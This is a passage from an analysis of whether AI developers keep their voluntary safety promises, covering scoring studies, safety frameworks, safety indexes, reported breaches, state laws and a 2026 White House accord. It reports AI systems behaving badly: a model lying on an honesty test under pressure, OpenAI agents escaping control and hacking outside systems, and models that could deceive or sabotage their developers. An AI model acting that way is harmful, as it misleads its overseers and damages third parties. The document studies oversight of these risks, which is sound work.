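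Companies also earned points for being members of the Forum, because the researchers accepted membership as evidence that a company shared information about risks. That accounts for perhaps two points of the ten-point gap between members and other companies, on a 30-point scale. The rest may simply reflect that large frontier developers publish more about their models. Nobody scored the companies before they signed, so the study doesn't show whether signing changed anything.

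### What silence can mean

A company that scores 0 may have done nothing, or may have done the work without disclosing it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that it is fair to judge companies on what they disclose, because the commitments were public and prominent and the companies had spoken in favor of transparency.

The companies promised disclosure itself only in the sixth commitment, on public reporting, which covers seven of the 30 indicators. Silence on those seven is a breach, and the companies averaged 64% on them. They averaged 50% on the other 23, where an unknown share of the points they missed was for work they did but never wrote up. Companies also have a good reason not to describe in detail how they protect model weights, because doing so would help a thief. The researchers acknowledge this, but note that for every indicator, at least one company published enough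 to pass.

In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, wrote to companies that had signed the White House commitments or a 2024 accord on AI in elections. It asked each company to state in writing by 16 January what it had done under each numbered commitment, for a report planned for February 2025.

Amazon (2025) replied twelve days late. It told the Center that it had worked with other companies to develop red-teaming methods that used their expertise in areas such as biological and nuclear risks. Wang and colleagues had given Amazon 0 for external red-teaming because they found no relevant evidence. The reply suggests that Amazon had more to report than it had published, though it does not establish that outsiders attacked its models. On security, Amazon described how customers could encrypt their data but did not mention who inside the company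 could access its model weights.

Google went through the White House commitments one by one. Under its promise to share information about risks with companies and governments, it listed, among other things, its signing of the Seoul commitments, which is poor evidence that it kept the earlier promise. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices and had signed only the election accord, answered within hours and pointed to an update it had already published. The Center's requests produced some new information, but the companies still decided what to include.

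Scores based on disclosure can also be too generous, since a company may describe a practice well but carry it out badly. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, a one-year review of the commitments, cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed internal tests of its GPT-4o model into a single week. Under the scoring study's rules, such a press report could not lower OpenAI's score. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital-policy group, complained to Transformer that even where companies claimed comprehensive red-teaming, outsiders did not know exactly what the companies had tested for or what the results were.

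### Vague wording and raters who disagree

Some of the White House commitments were hard to fail. All sixteen companies passed the indicator on joining a forum for safety standards because they had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. All sixteen also passed on reporting what their models can do, which a company selling a model would do anyway. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues explain that, because the commitments were worded so loosely, they required only the minimum they could defend and gave credit for good steps even where a company's other conduct contradicted them.

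Precise wording led to lower scores. The red-teaming commitment lists the dangers companies should test for, including a model's ability to copy itself, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had covered the whole list. Precise wording also led to clearer answers. When Transformer asked Meta about self-replication, a spokesperson said the company did not specifically test for it but did assess its models' autonomous cyber capabilities. Readers can judge whether that is good enough, but it is much harder to say what would count as failing to protect children.

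Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed the companies for a project called AI Lab Watch, told Transformer that most of them technically met most of the commitments, though often weakly. He said the commitment on bug bounties, for example, was worded so vaguely that even a programme that excluded many problems with the models arguably complied, and he criticised OpenAI's public programme for excluding model issues altogether. Wang and colleagues scored this as a yes-or-no question and gave OpenAI the point for including model issues. They cite a document from 2023, and Stein-Perlman was speaking in 2024, so a later change of policy probably does not explain the disagreement.

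The study's own scorers also disagreed fairly often. They gave the same initial score in 363 of 480 cases, or 75.6%, which Wang and colleagues call substantial agreement. With only two possible scores, however, a lot of agreement comes about by luck. If each scorer had awarded points at random in 53% of cases, they would still have agreed about half the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction for chance, comes to roughly

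(0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) = 0.51,

which statisticians usually describe as moderate. (This assumes that each scorer gave out about as many points as the final total.) The scorers differed on about seven of the 30 indicators for the average company. OpenAI finished one point ahead of Anthropic, so the order of the top two means very little, whereas the 21 points between OpenAI and Apple are too many to put down to the scorers' judgment. The team published its reasons for all 480 scores, and anyone who disagrees with one can recalculate the total.

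### Who published a safety framework, and how good it was

The Seoul signatories had promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris AI summit of February 2025. This promise is easier to track, because a company that has published nothing has plainly not kept it. In September 2024, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted only four published frameworks. Shortly after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, reported that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the promise. It credited some companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with policies that addressed dangers AI safety experts had warned about, such as biological weapons and models that deceive their developers.

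METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve frameworks as of December 2025. Four more companies had signed by then, bringing the total to twenty. Eight of the twenty (40%) still had no framework ten months after the deadline, even though this was their most easily checked commitment. The eight included IBM, Samsung, Mistral AI and all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai), whose lack of frameworks *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also records.

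METR also listed what the twelve frameworks contained. All of them addressed accountability and how the company would update the policy. Nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and eight gave conditions for halting development. A checklist like this doesn't distinguish firm rules from vague intentions, which is why the 2024 rubric had proposed grading frameworks by quality.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI, 2025) graded twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

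Whether a young industry should be held to the standards of nuclear power is arguable, and Stelling and colleagues allow that low scores may be natural at this stage. They also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best practice of any of its peers on every criterion. That comparison is harder for the companies to dismiss, because at least one company had already written each of those practices into its own framework.

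Anthropic scored 80% on the White House commitments and 34% on its framework, while Cohere scored 43% and 8%. The first study measured whether a company had published evidence of doing certain things at all, and the second compared its written plans with good risk management. A company's two scores could therefore differ even if its conduct hadn't changed, and people can usually find a percentage that supports either praise or criticism.

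### Did repeated scoring raise the scores?

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, has graded AI companies four times since late 2024. For the latest edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. They drew on public documents and on a survey that let companies fill in gaps, for instance about protection for whistleblowers, before the grades came out. The White House study did not rely on such a survey.

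The Future of Life Institute has become more open about the purpose of its index. In 2024 its president, Max Tegmark, said that the aim was not to shame anybody, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. By 2026 the institute was describing the index as a way to create reputational pressure, which means it hopes to increase L, the company's loss from exposure.

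| Company | Late 2024 | December 2025 | July 2026 (score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F | D | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D+ or lower | D | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | D− | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | not graded | D | F (0.47) |
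| Mistral AI | not graded | not graded | F (0.33) |

The leading companies' grades rose between 2024 and the end of 2025. Over the next seven months, only Meta's grade rose, while three companies' grades did not change and four fell. Repeated scoring has therefore not consistently coincided with better grades. Some of the changes are tiny. OpenAI lost its C+ with a score of 2.28, when the cutoff on the American scale the institute uses is 2.3.

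The early rise has several possible causes besides the index. The Seoul deadline fell between the first edition and the later ones and prompted companies to publish safety frameworks, which count toward their grades. Lawmakers were also making parts of the voluntary system mandatory. METR quotes California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The institute linked the fuller frameworks of 2026 to approaching compliance deadlines in the US and Europe, and attributed the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely to Chinese regulation. A company could also get a better grade by hiring more people to write policies and answer surveys, without making its models safer.

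The index's method could also affect the grades. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give the indicators, and the institute averages the results. It keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how closely the reviewers agreed, though they can for the White House study. Several reviewers also have strong public views. David Krueger of the University of Montreal called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous", and Sneha Revanur runs Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. These views don't make their grades wrong, but they make it easier for a company to dismiss a grade it dislikes as biased.

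An overall grade can also conceal the loss of an important promise. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds, and some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with this retreat. Yet Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept their overall grades, and Meta's went up. For a rival deciding whether to slow down, the pause pledge probably matters more than most of the other indicators combined.

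A pause pledge that depends on what competitors do can still be sensible, but a company can act on it only if someone can tell it what those competitors are doing. Published documents rarely show this.

Scoring may also work slowly and indirectly, through campaigners. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kogen of an older index, which ranks technology and telecommunications companies on their respect for users' rights. Kogen drew on internal documents and interviews with representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil-society groups, and found that the index gave campaigners clear and newsworthy material. If the AI index works in the same way, it might influence new laws before it changes any company's grade. Those laws would then be a rival explanation for better scores, but also partly an effect of scoring.

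Researchers could test the index's influence more directly by checking whether companies adopt the institute's recommendations more often than comparable measures that the reviewers did not ask for. In 2026, for example, the institute asked Anthropic to restore its pause commitment and OpenAI to end its leadership's power to override the company's internal Safety Advisory Group. A change that no approaching legal deadline required would be better evidence of the index's influence than another, longer safety framework.

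## What companies did after outsiders reported a breach

A report that a company broke a particular promise on a particular day is harder to dismiss than a low grade, which the company can call the reviewers' opinion. The company can correct the lapse, explain why it wasn't one, change the promise or say nothing. Since early 2025, reporters and watchdogs have made enough of these accusations against AI developers that the companies' responses can be compared.

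Many of the accusations came from the Midas Project, the watchdog that reported on the missing Seoul frameworks. Its public dashboard, Watchtower, lists releases that seem to violate the companies' safety policies, as well as changes to those policies. The project relies on published documents and what company spokespeople tell it. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several of the project's cases, but it is a campaigner's account, and the companies dispute parts of it.

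### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google had promised three times to publish safety information about its most capable models: at the White House in 2023, under a G7 code of conduct later that year, and in Seoul in May 2024. In Seoul it also promised to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments help assess its models' risks. On 25 March 2025 it opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without publishing any safety information.

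Reporters noticed the missing safety report within days. On 2 April Google DeepMind told Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", as Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. The company did not answer when they asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model. The next day Google's head of product for Gemini gave TechCrunch a different reason, saying the company had published no model card (a document describing how a developer built and tested a model) because it considered the release "experimental", according to a timeline in PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*.

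Google published a six-page model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release and a week after Fortune's article. The card did not mention outside testers. Twelve days later Google added that outsiders had tested the model, but did not name them. A longer report followed in late June.

On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of a "breach of trust" in an open letter published by PauseAI, an activist group. They asked it to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, commit to a timetable for safety reports, and name the outside testers (Nolan 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI", the British government's AI Security Institute. It did not say when those checks took place, and TIME established that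 the institute did not have access to the model before its release.

Google did publish the missing report, but late. Press coverage may have sped this up, but before Fortune's article appeared, Google had said the report was coming. The letter's clearest result came 157 days after the release, when Google named the institute. Google's statement did not accept the proposed definition of deployment or offer a timetable, so the company could still call its next early release experimental.

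In February 2026 the Midas Project raised a similar complaint about Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". The updated Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When pressed, it said it had also done further evaluations and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. The timing fits, but only someone with access to Google's systems could confirm it.

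### xAI's deadline and its limit on lying

When the Seoul deadline for safety frameworks arrived in February 2025, xAI published only a draft that was mostly placeholders. It set a new deadline of 10 May for the final version. The Midas Project noticed that xAI had missed this deadline, and Wiggers (2025) reported it in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* three days after it passed. xAI appears to have made no public comment. In July it released its Grok 4 model without a safety report. Fortune (2025) pointed out that xAI had promised in Seoul to disclose what its models could do.

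The finished framework is dated 20 August, 102 days after xAI's own deadline and six months after the one set in Seoul. xAI (2025) describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", which does not commit the company to using them. But the framework includes one rule that an outsider could check. According to Gallagher, xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure.

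About a week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9% on MASK. xAI said the threshold didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher replies that loss of control is arguably a bigger danger in models that act on their own, as coding models increasingly do. If xAI had meant to exempt coding models, it could have said so in the framework it had just finished. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the threshold. xAI may have made the model more honest, or may only have trained it until it passed.

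### Two disputes over OpenAI's frameworks

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main voluntary safety policy, calls for extra safeguards once a model's hacking ability reaches a level OpenAI labels High. Some of these safeguards protect against misalignment, meaning that the model deceives its developers or sabotages their work. The 2025 commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* observed that cybersecurity is the only risk category that triggers the misalignment safeguards.

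On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Within five days the Midas Project accused OpenAI of leaving out the misalignment safeguards. Much of its evidence came from OpenAI's system card, a longer kind of model card. In the card's introduction OpenAI wrote that it was activating the safeguards associated with the High rating, but on page 29 it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

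OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had intended the safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods). It said GPT-5.3-Codex had shown no such ability in proxy tests, and its internal Safety Advisory Group agreed. OpenAI also conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The Midas Project pointed out that the model's less advanced predecessor already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the campaign group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him, and two other outside readers, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, agreed.

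OpenAI's critics seem to have the stronger argument about what the text means. OpenAI disclosed its reading in the system card, so it wasn't hiding the omission. But that reading makes the safeguards depend on an ability that OpenAI can't measure well, and OpenAI announced it only when it released the model whose compliance depended on it. There is no sign that OpenAI added the safeguards because of the complaint.

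In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, in which it promised to assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. In September the Midas Project reported that OpenAI had assigned no tiers to the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied with the law. It said that the Preparedness Framework remained the basis of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices aligned with regulations. That doesn't explain the missing tiers, and *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) describes the reason as unclear. The Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control, so OpenAI's assessments under it couldn't replace the missing tiers.

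The main chapters of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, still cover the Preparedness Framework's categories. OpenAI could have added the tiers within those chapters, so the chapter order alone doesn't show whether it has since corrected the omission.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to pause if a model reached a dangerous level of capability before the matching safeguards were ready. In February 2026, Anthropic published a third version of the policy without that commitment. Because the company made the change openly, outsiders had no breach to report.

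Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A finding that a model had crossed a threshold would have forced a ruinous slowdown while competitors carried on. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

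If Karnofsky is right, a strict promise can distort the measurements meant to trigger it, and an outside witness who relies on the company's own tests would repeat the error. Dropping the promise removes the pressure to distort the measurements, but also removes the protection the promise offered. In July 2024 two commentators, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, predicted that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. Gallagher quotes the prediction but concludes that the policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone. This conclusion is close to Kaplan's own explanation and fits the assurance game.

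The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* noted an earlier, less dramatic change in April 2025, when OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework right before releasing its o3 model. New models expose gaps in old rules, so a rewrite just before a launch doesn't prove bad faith. But a tracker has to keep old versions of a policy and compare them, or it will measure the company's conduct only against the version that currently suits the company.

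### Counting the responses

| Episode | Raised by | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Google: Gemini 2.5 Pro report | Reporters | Correction, after 22 days in short form and about three months in full |
| xAI: unfinished framework | Midas Project | Apparent silence, then correction after 102 days |
| xAI: limit on lying | Midas Project | Explanation |
| Google: Deep Think evaluations | Midas Project | Explanation |
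| OpenAI: GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards | Midas Project | Explanation |
| OpenAI: missing risk tiers | Midas Project | Explanation |
| Anthropic: pause commitment | Anthropic itself | Changed promise |

Companies responded with a correction in two cases, an explanation in four and a changed promise in one. No company stayed silent indefinitely. These counts depend on the date chosen, because a month after its deadline xAI would have been counted as silent.

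Both corrections consisted of publishing a missing document, which takes little effort and is easy for outsiders to check. Where keeping the promise might have meant delaying a release or adding safeguards, the company defended its conduct. This fits the one-developer model, in which exposure is most likely to work when a developer gains little from breaking its promise. But OpenAI defended the absence of its risk tiers, even though publishing them also seems to require little effort.

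These seven cases can't show how often companies correct breaches. They involve only four companies, and the Midas Project raised five of them, so they largely reflect what one small organisation looks for. The companies also deny that several were breaches. Above all, only publicised cases could be counted. If companies committed 100 lapses and quickly corrected 80 of them after a private email, reporters might cover 5 of those 80, because fixed problems are less newsworthy, and 15 of the other 20. The public record would then show 5 corrections in 20 cases, or 25%, when the true figure was 80%. Lapses that no outsider discovers would have the opposite effect.

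One quiet fix is on record because the testers published it. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant, with some of its protections switched off, that rarely refused requests for help in evading the screening meant to stop people from obtaining dangerous biological material. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October, and OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every such request before the final report on 13 November. The versions with full protections had refused throughout, so this was a weakness in one layer of defence rather than a broken promise. OpenAI fixed it within two weeks, before any tracker could have known about it.

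### When the promise has legal force

Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and has barred them from making misleading statements about their compliance, so an outsider's accusation can now lead to legal consequences. Developers still decide what goes into the framework. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, described the duty as adopting a plan of one's choice and "changing it as needed, but not violating or lying about it".

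The law therefore lets a company change its promise but makes a false explanation riskier. If OpenAI's statement that it is confident in its compliance were misleading, the statement would be a further violation. The law may also discourage some corrections, because publishing missing risk tiers late might look like admitting an earlier violation.

The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Gallagher notes that Anthropic's annual revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion at the time of writing, so the maximum fine equalled about 26 minutes of revenue. That would hardly deter a company from releasing a valuable model, though a lawsuit could also drive away customers and force the company to hand over documents. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the legislature had weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

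Even so, the legal deadline seems to have worked better on xAI than the voluntary one. The company was six months late with the framework it had promised in Seoul, but two days before the California law took effect, it published a new version that it said complied with the law. It already had a framework to build on by then, so the comparison slightly overstates the law's effect. The Future of Life Institute also found that the fuller frameworks of 2026 had "weak teeth", and that some lacked numerical thresholds or truly independent audits.

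Legal force can also make companies more careful about what they promise. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher calls this document much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy because it defines risk tiers without tying binding safeguards to them. OpenAI also has two documents. When it announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company said that the new document focuses on specific regulatory obligations, while the older Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond legal requirements.

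The legal document is not always the narrower one, however. OpenAI's covers loss of control, which its voluntary policy omits. The law also reaches smaller disasters. It defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, while OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. (OpenAI says that its safeguards also address many lesser harms.)

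New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028.

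The Illinois audits will add a verifier, whereas California relies on the company's own account and whatever the attorney general can obtain. An auditor could have asked OpenAI which safeguards were running on GPT-5.3-Codex, instead of arguing over the meaning of page 29. But Gallagher warns that auditing achieves little if the standard is weak, since Anthropic would probably pass an audit against a framework designed to be easy to pass. Dean Ball, a policy writer, has defended the lack of detailed standards in California's law, arguing that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define good ones. He may be right, but without such standards an audit can only be as demanding as the company's own document.

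Signing the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks whether or not they sign. Signatories can use the Code to show that they meet these duties, while other companies have to show it some other way. Unlike a breach of the Seoul commitments, a breach of the Code can therefore directly become evidence in a regulator's case.

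The state laws may not last in their present form. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, without proposing a federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent verification. In June OpenAI proposed writing the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

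### Has a tracker's report led to official action?

No regulator appears to have publicly acted on a tracker's report that a frontier developer broke a safety promise. After the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint, the California attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny any investigation. The British letter, signed by 60 parliamentarians, had no legal authority.

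The nearest case is California's lawsuit against OpenAI in November 2026, which grew out of the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the attack in August and served a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Fortune published the Midas Project's complaint about the missing risk tiers 15 days before the subpoena, but the investigation was already under way, so the complaint can't have started it.

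Hugging Face knew it had been harmed and could identify who was responsible. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it days later. The state also says that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No tracker could have counted those incidents from published documents.

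California alleges that, even under subpoena, OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and that it responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). Two days after that report, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which described its general approach of containing models in isolated test environments, monitoring them and disclosing incidents.

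The state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and failing to follow its own policies, which is close to what SB 53 forbids. But the title page of the complaint cites California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. SB 53 could still enter the case, because the unfair-competition law lets the state rely on violations of other statutes. Until a court or regulator rules on what a safety framework requires of the company that wrote it, OpenAI can continue to deny the Midas Project's claim that it has not complied.

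## What a countersignature has added

A countersigner that never inspects anything can still change a company's incentives, mainly by increasing what the company loses when someone else exposes a breach. The most recent attempt at countersigning is the accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. The 2023 promises show what can happen when the countersigner leaves office. The closest precedent outside AI is a Geneva charity that has countersigned rebels' promises in civil wars for more than twenty years.

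### The accord of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is under 400 words long, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), an AFP report. Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to set up four layers of control, whose wording appears in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*:

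1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are meant to stop models hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
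4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports.

The second and fourth layers address the risk that executives will ignore internal safety warnings. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed such warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Executives would find it harder to ignore a team that also reported to independent directors.

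The third layer is weaker than it looks because the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work as intended, but the company decides what they are intended to do. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objected that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler 2026, *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*). A company with modest controls that work could pass the audit more easily than one with ambitious controls that sometimes fail. The auditor also reports to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish the findings.

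The accord sets no penalty for a breach. Trump called it "morally binding", and Eric Barbry, a French lawyer, asked AFP who would punish a company that failed to comply. But Barbry added that companies can't simply ignore such codes when calls for regulation are growing. Musk, one of the signatories, said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework".

### Who signed, and who had promised it before

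More than thirty people sat at the White House table, but only six company leaders signed: Amodei for Anthropic, Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and president Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Stan (2026) reports in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended. Both companies had signed the White House commitments of 2023. Microsoft develops its own models and holds stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic.

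All but one of the six companies that signed in 2026, xAI, had also signed in 2023. The Associated Press noted that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised them before (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The 2023 promises already included external testing, so the board committee and the internal checking team add more than the outside assessment does, at least on paper.

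So the accord is fairly shallow, in Downs and colleagues' sense of the word. OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before it signed. A tracker who counted that decision as compliance would credit the accord with something that had already happened.

### The deadlines of 3 December

The accord set no deadlines. On 3 December, 65 days after the signing, the six companies met the Super Intelligence Force, the task force Trump had set up to oversee AI. The White House then published the following deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

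| What each company is to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| "Aim" to have independent directors meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

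Outsiders could check some of these more easily than others. A company that has an auditor on 31 December can name the firm, and an announcement is public by definition. The minimum standards are internal, so a company could say it has them without showing anyone what they are. The last item is hardly a promise, because a company whose committee doesn't meet can still say it aimed to hold the meeting.

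Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet its deadline by signing a contract in December and receive its first audit report a year later, or much later. The published dates also don't cover how long a company has to fix a fault the auditor finds.

By 6 December none of the deadlines had arrived, so it was too early to say whether the companies would meet them. Some had a head start. Anthropic, for example, already had outside evaluators at work.

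The deadlines are the best evidence so far that a countersigner can add something after the ceremony. Without them, a company could have put off hiring an auditor indefinitely and denied that it had broken its word. But New York's safety law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the day after the first three deadlines, so most of the signatories already had a reason apart from the White House to get their safety procedures in order by then.

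### What became of the 2023 commitments

The White House that received the 2023 commitments promised to "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities" (White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*). When Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, the administration called the commitments cornerstones of responsible AI innovation (White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions*, 2024). That administration left office six months later. On his first day in office, Trump revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI, and the page about Apple now carries a notice that it is historical material "frozen in time".

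The companies said in 2023 that they intended to keep their promises until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force, so the promises did not expire with the administration. After January 2025, though, the office that had received them no longer had anyone whose job was to ask about them.

At least one of the sixteen signatories said explicitly that it would continue. In March 2025 the Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had removed the commitments from its website, and Anthropic responded that it remained committed to them. Amazon replied late to the Brennan Center, eight days after the change of administration, and still described what it had done under its promises. That suggests Amazon still accepted them, although the reply isn't a pledge about the future. A signatory that made no statement might have carried on or quietly stopped, and the arrangement didn't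 require it to say which.

In the Anthropic episode, a tracker also did the countersigner's job. A small nonprofit noticed the missing page, so nobody in government had to. But issuing a statement as a correction took Anthropic little effort, and it left open whether the company was still doing everything on the list.

The change of administration could serve as a rough natural experiment. Wang and colleagues scored what the sixteen companies had disclosed by the end of 2024, just before the countersigner left office. If researchers scored the same 30 indicators again, lower scores would suggest that having a recipient had mattered. The Future of Life Institute's grades for the leading companies rose during 2025, which is some evidence against a general collapse, though other pressures on the companies may explain the rise.

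### Geneva Call and the armed groups

Rebel groups can't join the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel landmines, because only states can. Geneva Call, a Swiss humanitarian organisation founded in 2000, offers them a substitute called a Deed of Commitment. A group's leaders sign a promise never to use, produce, acquire, transfer or stockpile these mines. Geneva Call signs too, and so does the government of the Canton of Geneva, which keeps the documents. Geneva Call later added Deeds on protecting children, on sexual violence, on health care and on preventing starvation.

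More than fifty groups had signed the landmine Deed by the end of the 2010s, and roughly two or three dozen had signed each of the Deeds on children and on sexual violence. A clause in the landmine Deed confirms that signing doesn't change a group's legal status, which matters because governments fear making rebels look legitimate by dealing with them.

Geneva Call does more than countersign. Under the landmine Deed, the group agrees to provide information and to allow inspections wherever mines may be present, and it accepts that Geneva Call may publicise a breach. In practice, Geneva Call checks compliance in three ways:

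- The groups report on what they have done to carry out the Deed.
- Local and international organisations working in the area pass on what they see.
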